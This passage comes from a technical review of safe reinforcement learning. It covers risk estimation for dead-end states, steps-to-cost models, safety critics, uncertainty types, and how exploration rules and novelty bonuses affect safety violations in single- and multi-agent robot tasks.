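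An agent can learn ρ\* with ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) set the reward to −1 for a bad final outcome and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. The best achievable return from a state is then the negative of the lowest achievable probability of a bad outcome. They applied this to records of intensive-care patients with sepsis and found states that looked like dead ends. By their estimate, 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced the chance of survival, and the estimates indicated serious deterioration 4 to 8 hours before clinicians intervened. These figures come from past records, and nobody changed patients' treatment to test them. Fatemi and colleagues also point out that the states next to a dead end may be the most important to flag, because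 they may offer the last chance to avoid it.

Which risk an agent should estimate depends on the decision it has to make. The risk under the current policy, ρ<sup>π</sup>, is the right quantity for predicting tomorrow's collisions, because the robots will still be following that policy. It is a poor guide to where a learning agent may go, because a state can look dangerous only because the agent is still unskilled. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a beginner who drives off a narrow road several times, concludes that narrow roads are very dangerous and never practises on them again. They instead estimate the risk under a separate policy trained only for safety. If that policy is the safest possible, this estimate is never higher than the one for the beginner's own policy, so it leaves the agent at least as much room to explore.

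### Chance and ignorance

A predicted risk of 50% can also mean either that the outcome is random or that the agent lacks the knowledge to predict it. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the usual terms, aleatoric uncertainty for the first and epistemic uncertainty for the second. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, so no amount of training removes it. Epistemic uncertainty is greatest in states the agent has hardly explored.

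One way to tell them apart is to train several networks on the same task and compare their predictions. In the method described in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025), each network predicts a whole distribution of outcomes through its quantiles. If θ<sub>τ</sub><sup>k</sup> is the value below which network k expects the outcome to fall with probability τ, then

$$\text{ignorance}=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_{k}(\theta_{\tau}^{k})\bigr]\qquad\qquad \text{chance}=\mathrm{Var}_{\tau}\bigl[\mathbb{E}_{k}(\theta_{\tau}^{k})\bigr]$$

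The first expression is the average disagreement between the networks. The second takes the networks' average prediction and measures how widely it spreads.

Suppose two networks predict the number of collisions, 0 or 1, in one crossing of the doorway. If both put the chance of a collision at 50%, the variance due to ignorance is 0 and the variance due to chance is 0.25. If one puts it at 5% and the other at 95%, the variance due to ignorance is 0.2025 and the variance due to chance is 0.0475. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, but the robot should respond differently. When the networks agree, more crossings will teach it little about the risk, so it should look for another way to cross. When they disagree, a few careful crossings would show which network is closer to the truth.

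Uncertainty from chance and uncertainty from ignorance are harder to separate with several agents. *Ensemble-MIX* (2025) points out that the random exploration of other agents adds the first kind, while unfamiliarity with their policies adds the second. It also cites work in which disagreement between networks picked up noisy states as well as unfamiliar ones. If a robot's networks disagree about the doorway, the disagreement may therefore reflect both noise and unfamiliarity.

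### What an agent learns from penalties alone

An agent that receives only rewards and penalties has no separate estimates of how dangerous a state is and how much risk comes from its own lack of skill, because it estimates only the expected return of each action, which combines the two.

A robot might receive a reward of 1 for crossing a doorway and −10 for a collision. Early in training it collides on 20% of its attempts, so the expected reward per attempt is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, compared with 0 for staying away. With practice its collision rate would fall to 2%, and the expected reward would rise to 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.78. But if the robot avoids the doorway because of the early estimate, it never gets that practice.

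Neural networks make this worse. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found that agents tend to rely too much on early experience and neglect useful evidence that comes later. An agent whose early experience consists mostly of accidents therefore remains cautious long afterwards.

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) gives a strong example of this in Island Navigation, a small grid world from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal on an island. Entering the water brings a penalty and ends the episode. Each episode used one of four layouts, with different water, start and goal positions, so that the agent could not simply memorise a route. The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates each action's Q-value, the return that action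 leads to. Its input was an image of the whole grid, including the water.

After its early penalties, the agent gave low Q-values to all states, including those well away from the water, and soon stopped exploring. It had no action for standing still, so it moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode ended at 100 steps. It avoided the water but failed to reach the goal consistently.

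Mani and colleagues then added one number to the agent's input, the distance in steps to the nearest water. This agent gave low values to cells next to the water and high values to cells three steps away. It explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal. The image already showed this distance, so the first agent must have had trouble learning to extract it from the image using only rewards. But the experimenters supplied the distance, and a real agent would have to learn something like it.

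The same caution appeared on a harder task, in which a simulated hand turns a pen and dropping it counts as a violation. Mani and colleagues trained the hand with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the single-agent method behind MACPO, which tries to keep each policy update within the safety limit. As they lowered the limit, the hand dropped the pen less often and learned less. At a limit of 0.01 drops per episode, it learned not to move.

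Periodically resetting part of the agent, which Nikishin and colleagues proposed as a remedy for early bias, does not suit a dangerous task. When Mani and colleagues tried resets with the DQN agent, failures rose significantly and performance hardly improved.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) shows that DQN agents periodically repeat catastrophes they had learned to avoid. Once an agent avoids a danger, its recent data contain fewer examples of it, and further training can overwrite what the agent learned. A stronger penalty would not reliably fix this, because an agent that avoids the danger also stops receiving the penalty.

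### Counting the steps to a violation

Mani and colleagues have the agent learn a substitute for the distance to water. They train a second network alongside the policy. This network, the steps-to-cost model, predicts how many steps remain before a violation from any state.

After each episode, the method labels each state with the number of actions the agent took from there before it reached an unsafe state. If a robot collides at step 37, the state at step 36 gets the label 1 and the state at step 30 gets the label 7. If the agent never reaches an unsafe state, every state in the episode gets the label H<sub>s</sub>, the safety horizon, which was 80 steps for two of the tasks and 40 for the others. Even the states just before the end of the episode get this label, although the agent might have reached an unsafe state soon afterwards if the episode had continued.

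The network outputs a probability p<sub>t</sub>(s) for each number of steps t from 1 to H<sub>s</sub>. The last of these stands for staying safe over the whole horizon. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(s)=-\sum_{t=1}^{H_s}\mathbb{1}\bigl[\delta(s)=t\bigr]\,\log p_t(s)$$

where δ(s) is the label. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when t matches the label and 0 otherwise, so only one term remains: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what actually happened. If it gave that outcome 80%, the loss is 0.22, and if it gave it 10%, the loss is 2.3. When the same state gets different labels on different visits, the loss is lowest if the predicted probabilities match how often each label occurred.

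To keep the output small, the method groups the steps into bins of four, so a horizon of 40 gives ten numbers. Suppose the robot has stood in front of the doorway ten times. A collision followed after two steps in three cases and after nine steps in one, and the shift passed without a collision in the other six. The ideal output for that state is 0.3 in the first bin, 0.1 in the third, 0.6 in the last and 0 elsewhere.

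Finally, the method appends these numbers to the state, and the policy receives both:

$$s'=\bigl(s,\;p_1(s),\dots,p_{H_s}(s)\bigr)$$

With camera images, it appends them to the features that a network extracts from the image. The underlying algorithm still enforces the safety limit, and the method itself doesn't block actions or add penalties. But the policy can now respond directly to how close the agent is to danger, as the DQN agent did on the island.

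The training data come from a buffer of recent episodes that discards the oldest as it fills. The prediction therefore averages over several recent policies, which places it between ρ<sup>π</sup> and ρ\*. Mani and colleagues call it state-centric, and it does depend less on the current policy than an ordinary cost estimate does. But if all the recent policies drove badly, the doorway will still look more dangerous than it is.

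### What the experiments found

Mani and colleagues compared CPO with and without the steps-to-cost model on four simulated tasks, training each version five times with different random seeds. The model started untrained, so it had no prior knowledge of the hazards. AdroitHandPen is the pen task, with a limit of 0.1 drops per episode. In SafeMetaDrive, a car drives through traffic and collisions count as cost. In the two Safety Gym tasks, a simple robot has to avoid hazards while reaching a goal (PointGoal1) or pressing buttons in the right order (PointButton1).

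| Task | Measure | CPO | CPO with steps-to-cost model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdroitHandPen | Return | 4154 ± 1798 | 7176 ± 1392 |
| | Failures during training | 6667 ± 363 | 4797 ± 931 |
| SafeMetaDrive | Success rate | 0.088 ± 0.1 | 0.47 ± 0.34 |
| | Total cost during training | 2715 ± 366 | 1997 ± 151 |
| PointGoal1 | Return | 6.25 ± 3.28 | 11.63 ± 2.28 |
| | Cost per 100 training steps | 1.61 ± 0.12 | 1.49 ± 0.03 |
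| PointButton1 | Return | 0.91 ± 0.70 | 2.21 ± 1.16 |
| | Cost per 100 training steps | 1.64 ± 0.06 | 1.53 ± 0.05 |

The agents with the model learned more and committed fewer violations on every task. Failures and cost fell by more than a quarter on the first two tasks, but the cost rate fell by only about 7% on the Safety Gym tasks. Returns on the Safety Gym tasks roughly doubled, so there the model mainly improved performance at a similar level of risk.

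Because there were only five runs and the spread is wide, especially for success in driving, the direction of the results is more convincing than any single figure. Mani and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other constrained algorithms, and both averages improved in all twelve further pairings, though sometimes only slightly. With an algorithm called CRPO, for example, the total cost in driving fell only from 2966 to 2889.

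Training is still unsafe in absolute terms. The better version dropped the pen 4,797 times. Safety Gym episodes normally last 1,000 steps, so a rate of 1.49 per 100 steps is about 15 per episode, above the limit of 10.

The model also helped when the input was harder to interpret. On PointGoal1 with colour camera images, CPO's return rose from 2.54 to 8.13 and its cost per 100 steps fell from 2.0 to 1.7. This fits the island experiment, where the agent could observe the water but still failed to infer how near it was.

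To find out which part of the method mattered, Mani and colleagues tried other additions to the state. Adding a single number, the expected likelihood of a violation under the current policy, did not help because, they explain, CPO already estimates this to enforce its limit. Adding a distribution over steps learned only from the current policy's episodes did help. Learning the distribution from many recent policies helped most, which they attribute to wider coverage of the states and to predictions that shift less with each policy update. Both the information about timing and the broader data therefore seem to contribute.

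If the predictions describe the states and not just one policy, they should help with another task that has similar hazards. A model trained on PointButton1 and then frozen sped up learning on PointGoal1, but a model trained from scratch on PointGoal1 ended with better performance because the hazards are distributed differently there. When the transferred model continued to learn, final performance matched that of the model trained from scratch, and the agent got within its limit sooner.

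### Danger beyond the horizon

Mani and colleagues acknowledge that their model fails on a long one-way track that leads to an unsafe state, though they consider such cases untypical of most robots. For example, if a robot enters a 200-step corridor where it cannot turn round and will fall down a shaft at the far end, the entrance looks safe with a horizon of 40 steps. The model detects the danger only about 160 steps later, when the robot can no longer avoid the fall.

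A safety critic can do better here. It is a network that estimates how likely an action in a given state is to lead to a violation, and it learns by passing danger backwards from one step to the one before:

$$Q_c(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;c+(1-c)\,\gamma_c\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_c(s',a')\bigr]$$

Now s′ means the next state and a′ the next action. If the action causes a violation, c is 1 and so is the estimate. Otherwise the estimate is the next step's estimate multiplied by a discount factor γ<sub>c</sub>. Without discounting (γ<sub>c</sub> = 1), repeated updates eventually give the entrance to the corridor a risk of 1. With γ<sub>c</sub> = 0.99, it gets 0.99<sup>199</sup>, or about 0.14. Zhang and colleagues proved that this still identifies a dead end in an environment without randomness, because the estimate for the safest policy is exactly 0 in every safe state. But a learned estimate has errors,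 and 0.14 is much easier to confuse with 0 than 0.9 is.

The critic's single number doesn't show when a collision is likely. Without discounting, it could be 0.4 both for a state where collisions usually happen within two steps and for one where they happen after thirty, but the robot has to brake immediately only in the first. However, the critic scores each action separately, so other methods can use it to reject dangerous actions, while the steps-to-cost model scores only the state.

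In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a critic to estimate the probability that a simulated four-legged robot will stay upright for the next H steps. A fall often begins with a slight scuff of the foot several steps earlier, so checking only the next step would catch it too late. Training gives more weight to states shortly before a fall, because earlier states are less certain to have caused it. Longer horizons caught more of the slow failures, but they made the critic harder to train and could make it overcautious when conditions changed.

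Lengthening the horizon does not help when a trajectory is unsafe but no single state in it is. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle whose average speed over a stretch exceeds a limit. It therefore labels whole or partial trajectories as safe or unsafe and works out the risk of individual states from those labels.

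### What the estimates miss in rarely visited states

The steps-to-cost model gives a distribution for any state, including one the agent has never seen, but the distribution doesn't show how much data it is based on. If three quarters of the probability is in the last bin, the agent may have passed through that state safely many times, or the network may be extrapolating from similar states. Multiplier networks, which learn a separate penalty weight for each state and so also produce a map of risk, must extrapolate in the same way.

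A safety critic has the same weakness, and one remedy is to make it pessimistic. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adds a term to the training objective that raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the data. The critic therefore gives rarely tried actions a higher risk estimate than the data alone would. The method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. But the term applies only in states where the agent already has data, so it doesn't directly protect the agent in a new part of the floor. Pessimism also slows learning. In Mani and colleagues' tests, this method stayed within the limit better than the alternative but performed worse on the task.

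Estimates of ρ\* tend to understate risk. They are calculated as if the agent will take the safest action, so if the network underestimates the risk of one untried action, the whole state looks safe. The error then passes back to earlier states. Zhang and colleagues reduce the problem by training the critic only on actions that appear in the data. Fatemi and colleagues note that their method misses more dead ends and raises fewer false alarms because networks tend to overestimate values.

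Ju and colleagues train several critics and average only the most pessimistic predictions. The critics' predictions tend to differ where data is scarce, so the combined estimate is more cautious there, although the critics can still all be wrong in the same way. Methods that expand a known safe region address the same problem with Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach an error margin to each prediction.

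Even a well-trained critic can get worse at recognizing danger as the policy improves, because failures become rare and the training data consist almost entirely of safe states. Ju and colleagues keep unsafe examples in a separate store and draw a fixed share of every training batch from it. This keeps past failures in the training data but distorts the critic's probability estimates. If 1% of real examples are unsafe but half of each batch is, a state with a true risk of 1% will get an estimate of about 50%, leaving aside the extra weighting for nearby falls. The critic can still rank states by danger, but its output needs correcting before it can be read as a frequency.

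No training method eliminates the shortage of data. *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) argues that safety-critical events on the road are so rare that most driving data contain little information about them, and that the amount of data needed often grows dramatically with their rarity. If a robot makes n crossings without a hit, this shows with 95% confidence only that the risk per crossing is below about 3/n. Establishing that the risk is below 0.002 therefore takes 1,500 crossings without a hit. If the risk is 0.002, the robot will hit something an average of three times in 1,500 crossings.

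## Choosing how the agents explore

Knowing which states are risky helps a learning robot only if it explores differently in those states. Most exploration rules work the same way in every state. Some make the robot's actions random and others reward it for reaching unfamiliar places, so they lead to safety violations in different ways.

### Random actions

The simplest rule is ε-greedy selection. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as choosing the best-known action with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε. The random choice doesn't depend on anything the agent has learned, so a robot that has crashed at a doorway a hundred times is as likely to drive into it when picking at random as it was before the first crash.

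Suppose an episode has 50 steps, 5 of them beside a hazard, and one of the agent's four actions leads into the hazard. With ε = 0.2, the agent takes that action by chance in 0.2/4 = 5% of the risky steps. The probability that an episode ends in a violation is

$$1-(1-0.05)^5 = 22.6\%.$$

The other 45 steps add nothing to this risk. If the agent lowers ε to 0.02 in the five risky steps and keeps it at 0.2 elsewhere, the probability falls to

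$$1-(1-0.005)^5 = 2.5\%.$$

The agent avoids almost nine tenths of the violations, while its average number of exploratory actions per episode falls by only 9%, from 10 to 9.1, ignoring episodes that end early.

But all the lost exploration is in the risky states. Suppose the agent can discover a shortcut only by taking one particular random action at a risky state, such as a sideways step. It needs 20 visits on average with ε = 0.2 and 200 with ε = 0.02. At either rate, it enters the hazard once on average before it finds the shortcut, because each visit is equally likely to produce the harmful action and the useful one. The lower rate therefore reduces total violations only if there is nothing left to discover at the state, or if training ends before the agent finds the shortcut.

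The benefit also depends on identifying the risky steps accurately. If the agent fails to recognise one of the five risky steps and explores there at the full rate, the chance of a violation rises from 2.5% to 6.9%. If it instead mistakes 20 harmless steps for risky ones, its exploratory actions fall from 9.1 to 5.5 per episode.

Doan, Le and Ta (2025), in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, show how much false alarms can limit exploration. Their agents had to cross small grids without stepping into lava, and earned a reward only at the goal. An earlier method checked the agent's proposed action in every state and treated any action with a below-average score as unsafe. Some action is nearly always below average, so the method rejected harmless moves even far from the lava. Its agent stayed near the start and never reached the goal.

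Doan and colleagues added a check on the state itself. They trained a network to give similar codes to images of equally safe states and different codes to images of states that differ in safety. The agent compares the code for its current state with stored codes of unsafe states, and checks its action only if the codes are close. With this change, the agent explored the whole grid and reached the goal. It entered unsafe states much less often than agents with no safety check, but more often than the agent that never finished. Doan and colleagues attribute the increase to its wider exploration. They trained each method only three times, and results varied widely on two of the three grids.

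*Learning When to Act* (2026) varies the exploration rate without a map of the hazards. Its agent, which learns how to time its actions, uses the rule

$$\varepsilon(s_t)=\varepsilon_0\,\bigl(1-|\Delta w_{t-1}|\bigr),$$

where Δw is the latest change in a measure of the agent's own condition, on a scale where 1 is the largest change. With ε<sub>0</sub> = 0.2, a change of 0.9 lowers the rate to 0.02. The agent thus relies on familiar behaviour when its condition is unstable, contrary to the usual advice to explore where uncertainty is greatest. The rule suits trouble that builds up gradually. A robot that approaches the doorway smoothly would keep exploring at the full rate until it collided.

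How close an agent goes to a hazard also depends on whether its learning algorithm accounts for the agent's random actions. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, recall a classic experiment in which two ε-greedy agents learn to walk past a cliff. The SARSA agent learned a route away from the edge, because SARSA estimates the return of the actions the agent takes, including random ones. The Q-learning agent learned the shorter route along the edge, because Q-learning estimates returns as if the agent will make no more random moves. That route is best once the agent stops exploring, but during training a single random step can send the agent over the cliff.

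### Noise on continuous actions

A robot chooses a steering angle or a motor force from a continuous range, so it usually explores by adding random noise to the action it estimates to be best. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2012) called the standard deviation of this noise, σ, the "risk parameter", because more noise makes the agent more likely to reach distant, unfamiliar states.

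They tested the idea on a simulated car that already had a safe but slow way of parking. With σ = 0.0009, the car never hit anything in 500 attempts, but it parked only slightly better than before. With σ = 0.09, it found a shorter route and earned the highest reward, but collided about 79 times. Raising σ to 0.9 caused many more collisions and lowered the reward.

A second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, showed the same pattern at much lower noise levels. The best results came with σ = 0.00009, a thousandth of the best value for parking, so an operator cannot carry a safe noise level over from one task to another. García and Fernández suggest starting with very little noise and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage is too high, but this means an operator may find the safe limit only after causing too much damage.

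The same noise also becomes less dangerous as the policy improves. In the pole task with σ = 0.00009, the agent failed 126 times in the first 4,000 attempts and 117 times in the next 8,000, less than half the rate. It had learned to keep the pole closer to upright, so a random push was less likely to tip it over.

Violations can rise much faster than the noise. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution and a robot passes a shelf with a margin of three standard deviations. A single noisy step has a 0.13% chance of taking it into the shelf. Doubling the noise reduces the margin to one and a half standard deviations and raises the chance to 6.7%, about fifty times as high.

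*SafeExplorer* (2026) reports a similar acceleration for a simulated running robot. Its method includes a recovery controller that takes over near danger. The experiment added noise to every action, including the recovery actions. The figures are means and standard deviations over training runs.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Reward | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4609 ± 1062 | 164 ± 211 |
| 0.05 | 4212 ± 587 | 182 ± 267 |
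| 0.10 | 2813 ± 981 | 388 ± 329 |
| 0.20 | 1863 ± 542 | 1659 ± 1807 |

The smallest amount of noise made no clear difference. At 0.20, the noise was about as large as the recovery actions, so it could cancel them. The number of falls varied so much between runs that only the last increase in noise produced a large change relative to that variation. The noise was a stress test, so the experiment measures the harm it does, but not what the robot might gain by exploring with it.

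### Rewarding random behaviour

A designer can also keep an agent exploring by rewarding it for being unpredictable. Policy entropy measures how random the agent's choice of action is in a given state:

$$H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\ln \pi(a\mid s)$$

With four actions, the entropy is 0 if the agent always picks the same one and ln 4, or about 1.39, if it picks all four equally often. Maximum-entropy methods add this quantity to the reward at every step:

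$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\bigl(r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The temperature α sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. Under this objective, the best policy picks each action with a probability proportional to e<sup>Q/α</sup>, where Q is the action's expected return, including later entropy bonuses. Unlike under ε-greedy selection, harmful actions therefore become rarer as the agent learns how bad they are. If three actions are equally good and a fourth, which enters the hazard, is worth 2 less, the agent enters the hazard 0.6% of the time with α = 0.5 and 4.3% of the time with α = 1. An agent that has not yet learned the difference enters it 25% of the time. Even after learning, the probability never falls to zero.

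The bonus can also make an agent prefer the wrong state. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) built a small example in which the agent moves to a good state or a bad one, then picks a number between −1 and 1. In the good state, numbers within 0.1 of zero earn a reward of 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1. An agent that maximizes only reward should go to the good state and pick a number near zero.

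A choice spread evenly over a range of width w has entropy ln w. In the bad state the agent can use the whole range, of width 2, without losing reward, so with α = 1 the state is worth −1 + ln 2, or about −0.3. In the good state it has to stay within a range of width 0.2, which makes the state worth 1 + ln 0.2, or about −0.6. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used maximum-entropy algorithm, learned to go to the bad state, which has the higher value, while PPO, the single-agent method behind MAPPO, learned to go to the good state.

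In simulation, SAC also did worse than PPO at steering a fast car, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. At critical moments in the first two tasks, only a few actions could bring the vehicle back on course. SAC did better on three other tasks, including one where the agent had to find its way around a wall.

Zhang, Chang and Gao then trained a version of SAC with two value estimates, one with the entropy bonus and one without it. Where the two differed greatly, the agent learned from the estimate without the bonus. This mostly corrected the behaviour of the car and the quadrotor. Like the lower ε beside the hazard, this method reduces randomness only where randomness does harm. The researchers do not recommend it as a practical algorithm, because comparing the two estimates is unrealistic in problems with many dimensions. They measured task performance but did not count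 safety violations.

Massiani and colleagues found that an entropy bonus can make a trained policy safer. Beside the cliff in their grid world, only three of the four actions are safe, so a safe policy can collect at most ln 3, or about 1.10, in entropy per step there. With a large enough penalty for falling, the agent therefore kept away from the edge, and it kept further away at higher temperatures. Policies for a simulated pendulum and a hopping robot also withstood stronger disturbances when trained at higher temperatures. However, the hopping robot moved more slowly, and in some training runs it learned to stand still. The penalty also has to rise with the temperature, because a high enough temperature outweighs any fixed penalty.

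The two findings are compatible because the bonus favours states with many acceptable actions. This helps a robot that can go round a hazard, but discourages a robot from using a doorway where only one or two actions are safe. The pendulum and hopping tests used only each policy's most likely action, so they provide little evidence about violations during training, when the agent carries out its random choices.

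### Rewarding new situations

Random steps rarely take an agent far. A robot that moves one cell left or right at random for 100 steps typically ends up about ten cells from where it began. A novelty bonus gives the agent extra reward for reaching states it has rarely visited, so it can learn to travel to them.

One possible goal is to maximise observation entropy, which measures how varied the agent's situations are. It has the same formula as policy entropy, but uses the share of time the agent spends on each observation instead of the probability of each action. Either entropy can be high while the other is low. For example, a robot that follows a fixed tour of the warehouse has high observation entropy but zero policy entropy.

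A novelty bonus avoids the accidental wrong move at the doorway, but it also takes no account of danger, and the agent may deliberately enter states beside a hazard. These states earn large bonuses because the agent usually has little experience of them, and its risk estimates are least reliable there. Only a penalty or a safety check counteracts the bonus.

### Why several agents need more exploration where they can collide

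The figures below are a derivation from simple assumptions, not measurements. Suppose that each pair of robots collides with a probability of 1% per episode, independently of the other pairs. With n robots there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the probability of at least one collision is

$$1-0.99^{\,n(n-1)/2}.$$

If each pair of robots independently has a 1% chance of colliding, the chance of at least one collision is 1% for 2 robots, 9.6% for 5 and 36.4% for 10. Real pairs are not independent, since a queue at a doorway brings many robots together at once, but the number of pairs that could collide still grows roughly with the square of the team's size.

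Lowering ε also makes useful discoveries rarer. Suppose two robots meet at the doorway and can pass only if one backs up while the other turns aside, and neither has learned its move yet. With ε = 0.2 and four actions to choose from, each robot makes the right move by chance with a probability of 0.05. Both do so at once with a probability of 0.0025, so the discovery takes 400 visits on average. If only one robot cuts ε to 0.02, the average rises to 4,000 visits, and if both do, it rises to 40,000.

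The robots have to discover how to pass each other in the same place where they can collide, so agents need more exploration in the states where exploration is most dangerous. The table gives the average number of visits and collisions before the robots discover how to pass. It assumes that each robot also has one action that causes a collision whatever the other does.

| What the discovery requires | Visits, ε = 0.2 | Collisions, ε = 0.2 | Visits, ε = 0.02 | Collisions, ε = 0.02 |
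|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot makes one particular move (one robot present) | 20 | 1 | 200 | 1 |
| Two robots explore independently and make the right moves together | 400 | 39 | 40,000 | 399 |
| Two robots always explore at the same moments | 80 | 7 | 800 | 7 |

When two robots explore independently, exploring less often increases the number of collisions per discovery. The chance of a collision on each visit falls about tenfold, but the chance of a discovery falls a hundredfold. The last row assumes that the robots share a signal telling both to explore at once, after which each picks an action at random. This avoids the many visits in which only one robot explores. Coordinating when to explore may therefore improve safety more than exploring less often.

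Communication can help agents coordinate near danger. In Patel and Truong's method, Co2PO, each warning contains a summary of the agent's position, a signal of its intentions and a flag about giving way. But agents have to learn to predict hazards and use the warnings, which explains the violations early in training.

Zheng and colleagues' results are consistent with the derivation but do not test it. Under their method, three robots pushing a load together succeeded safely 36% of the time with one obstacle, 16% with two and 3.5% with three. More obstacles create more ways to fail while the robots learn to push together, but they also make the load harder to steer.

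### E2C: rewarding varied observations in a team

Aydeniz and colleagues designed E2C (entropic exploration for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning) to keep a team exploring under a safety limit. It adds a novelty bonus to constrained MAPPO, which penalises cost through Lagrange multipliers. Each agent's bonus is based on its own observations.

In tasks with simple observations, E2C groups similar observations together and counts them. In more complex tasks, it measures the distance to earlier observations:

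$$b_{\text{count}}(o)=\frac{1}{n(o)}\qquad\qquad b_{\text{neighbour}}(o)=\ln\bigl(D_k(o)+1\bigr)$$

Here n(o) is the number of times the agent has seen observation o in the current episode, including now, and D<sub>k</sub>(o) is the distance from o to its k-th nearest neighbour among the episode's earlier observations. Under the count-based bonus, a robot that sees ten new observations earns 10, while one that alternates between two observations for ten steps earns about 4.6. The nearest-neighbour version suits detailed observations, such as joint angles, because an agent almost never sees exactly the same values twice. Aydeniz and colleagues set k to 5 or 10, depending on the task.

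In the rover tasks, they multiplied the bonus by the value of nearby targets. In the locomotion tasks, they added 0.3 times the bonus to the ordinary reward. In three small games with moving particles, agents learned safe, cooperative behaviour from the bonus alone.

They avoid policy entropy because it makes every action more random, including those taken beside another agent. An observation bonus can reward a precise manoeuvre that brings the agent somewhere new. They also argue that such a bonus changes the size of the learning gradient but not its direction, which is doubtful as a general claim. The bonus rescales the contribution of each sampled action, so the sum of those contributions can point in a different direction.

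The visit counts reset every episode, so the agent gets a full bonus the first time it enters a dangerous place in each episode, even if it has been there a thousand times before. The multipliers have to outweigh that bonus throughout training.

Aydeniz and colleagues also prove a bound on how much a policy update can raise the team's cost. The new expected cost is at most the sum of the old cost, the estimated effect of one agent's policy change, and an allowance that grows with the distance all the agents' policies have moved. At the discount factor of 0.9 used in the experiments, the allowance is 360 times that distance times the largest difference a single joint action can make to expected cost, so the bound is useful only for very small updates. It also assumes that the agents' combined observations reveal the full state. The trained agents use a simpler approximation that limits the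 size of each update, so the bound does not guarantee their safety.

The experiments covered six domains, with 10 training runs per method. In the individual version, each agent's limit was an equal share of the team's limit.

| Domain | What counts as a cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Rover exploration, 6 to 10 rovers | Collisions | Reward similar to unconstrained MAPPO at about half the cost |
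| Physical deception | Collisions | Similar final reward for all constrained methods; E2C with a team limit reached its peak in about half the steps |
| Keep away | Collisions | More reliable performance than constrained MAPPO |
| Predator prey | Collisions | More reliable performance than constrained MAPPO |
| Ant, two agents controlling one robot | Toppling or coming too close to a wall | Higher return and lower cost than constrained MAPPO |
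| HalfCheetah, two agents controlling one robot | Coming too close to moving bombs | Higher return and lower cost than constrained MAPPO |

The rover tasks most resemble the example of the two robots at the doorway. In the main comparison, three or four rovers must observe a target at the same time, and the team receives its reward only at the end of the episode. The rovers therefore have to gather in one place, where they can collide, before they learn that gathering leads to a reward.

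The halved cost compares E2C with a method that has no safety limit, so it combines the effects of the limit and the bonus. A smaller test with six rovers separates these effects better by comparing E2C with constrained MAPPO, with and without a policy entropy bonus, under individual limits. When two rovers had to meet and the cost limit was only 2, constrained MAPPO with the entropy bonus did worst. Its agents could not stay within the limit, so their penalties kept growing. Without the entropy bonus, constrained MAPPO had a slightly lower cost than E2C but performed the task much worse. The limit therefore probably accounts for most of the safety in this test, while the novelty bonus accounts for the gain in reward at a small extra cost.

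When four rovers had to meet under looser limits, the two versions of constrained MAPPO had similar costs and E2C again earned more reward. Policy entropy thus did the most harm under a tight limit. The listed settings include only one entropy coefficient, 0.001, so the experiments do not show whether a different value, or one that decreases near hazards, would have done better.

In keep away and predator prey, the constrained agents without E2C explored so little early in training that they stood still to avoid collisions and failed the task. Mani and colleagues' agents became too cautious in much the same way.

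Team limits did better than individual limits as the number of rovers grew, including in the hardest test, which had ten rovers and required four per target. They made no significant difference in keep away and predator prey. In the locomotion tasks, the agents control parts of the same robot, so the two kinds of limit are equivalent. A later short paper, *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2025), tests E2C on two particle tasks. Both versions earned more reward than constrained MAPPO, and the team version did best in one task.

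The advantage of team limits may come from sharing the limit or from estimating cost with all the agents' observations. An experiment with unequal individual limits and a shared cost estimate could separate these effects.

Aydeniz and colleagues report average cost but do not break violations down by state, so their results do not show whether E2C made the agents more careful near one another or kept them apart for longer. They also do not test exploration that varies with risk, since the bonus has the same form in a crowded passage as on open ground.

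### Exploring without losing the task

A novelty bonus can disrupt teamwork even without causing accidents. When one agent leaves its usual role to explore, the team's reward may fall, and the other agents may respond by abandoning behaviour that worked. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, limit this loss with EFXplorer, which maximises novelty while keeping the team's return at or above that of a reference policy, usually the previous one.

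For each action, the method compares two numbers. One is how much the joint action improves the expected team return over the reference policy. The other is how far the agent's expected novelty exceeds a target, which the method calls an exploration budget. The agent learns from the smaller of the two:

$$\min\{\text{improvement in the task},\ \text{novelty above the budget}\}$$

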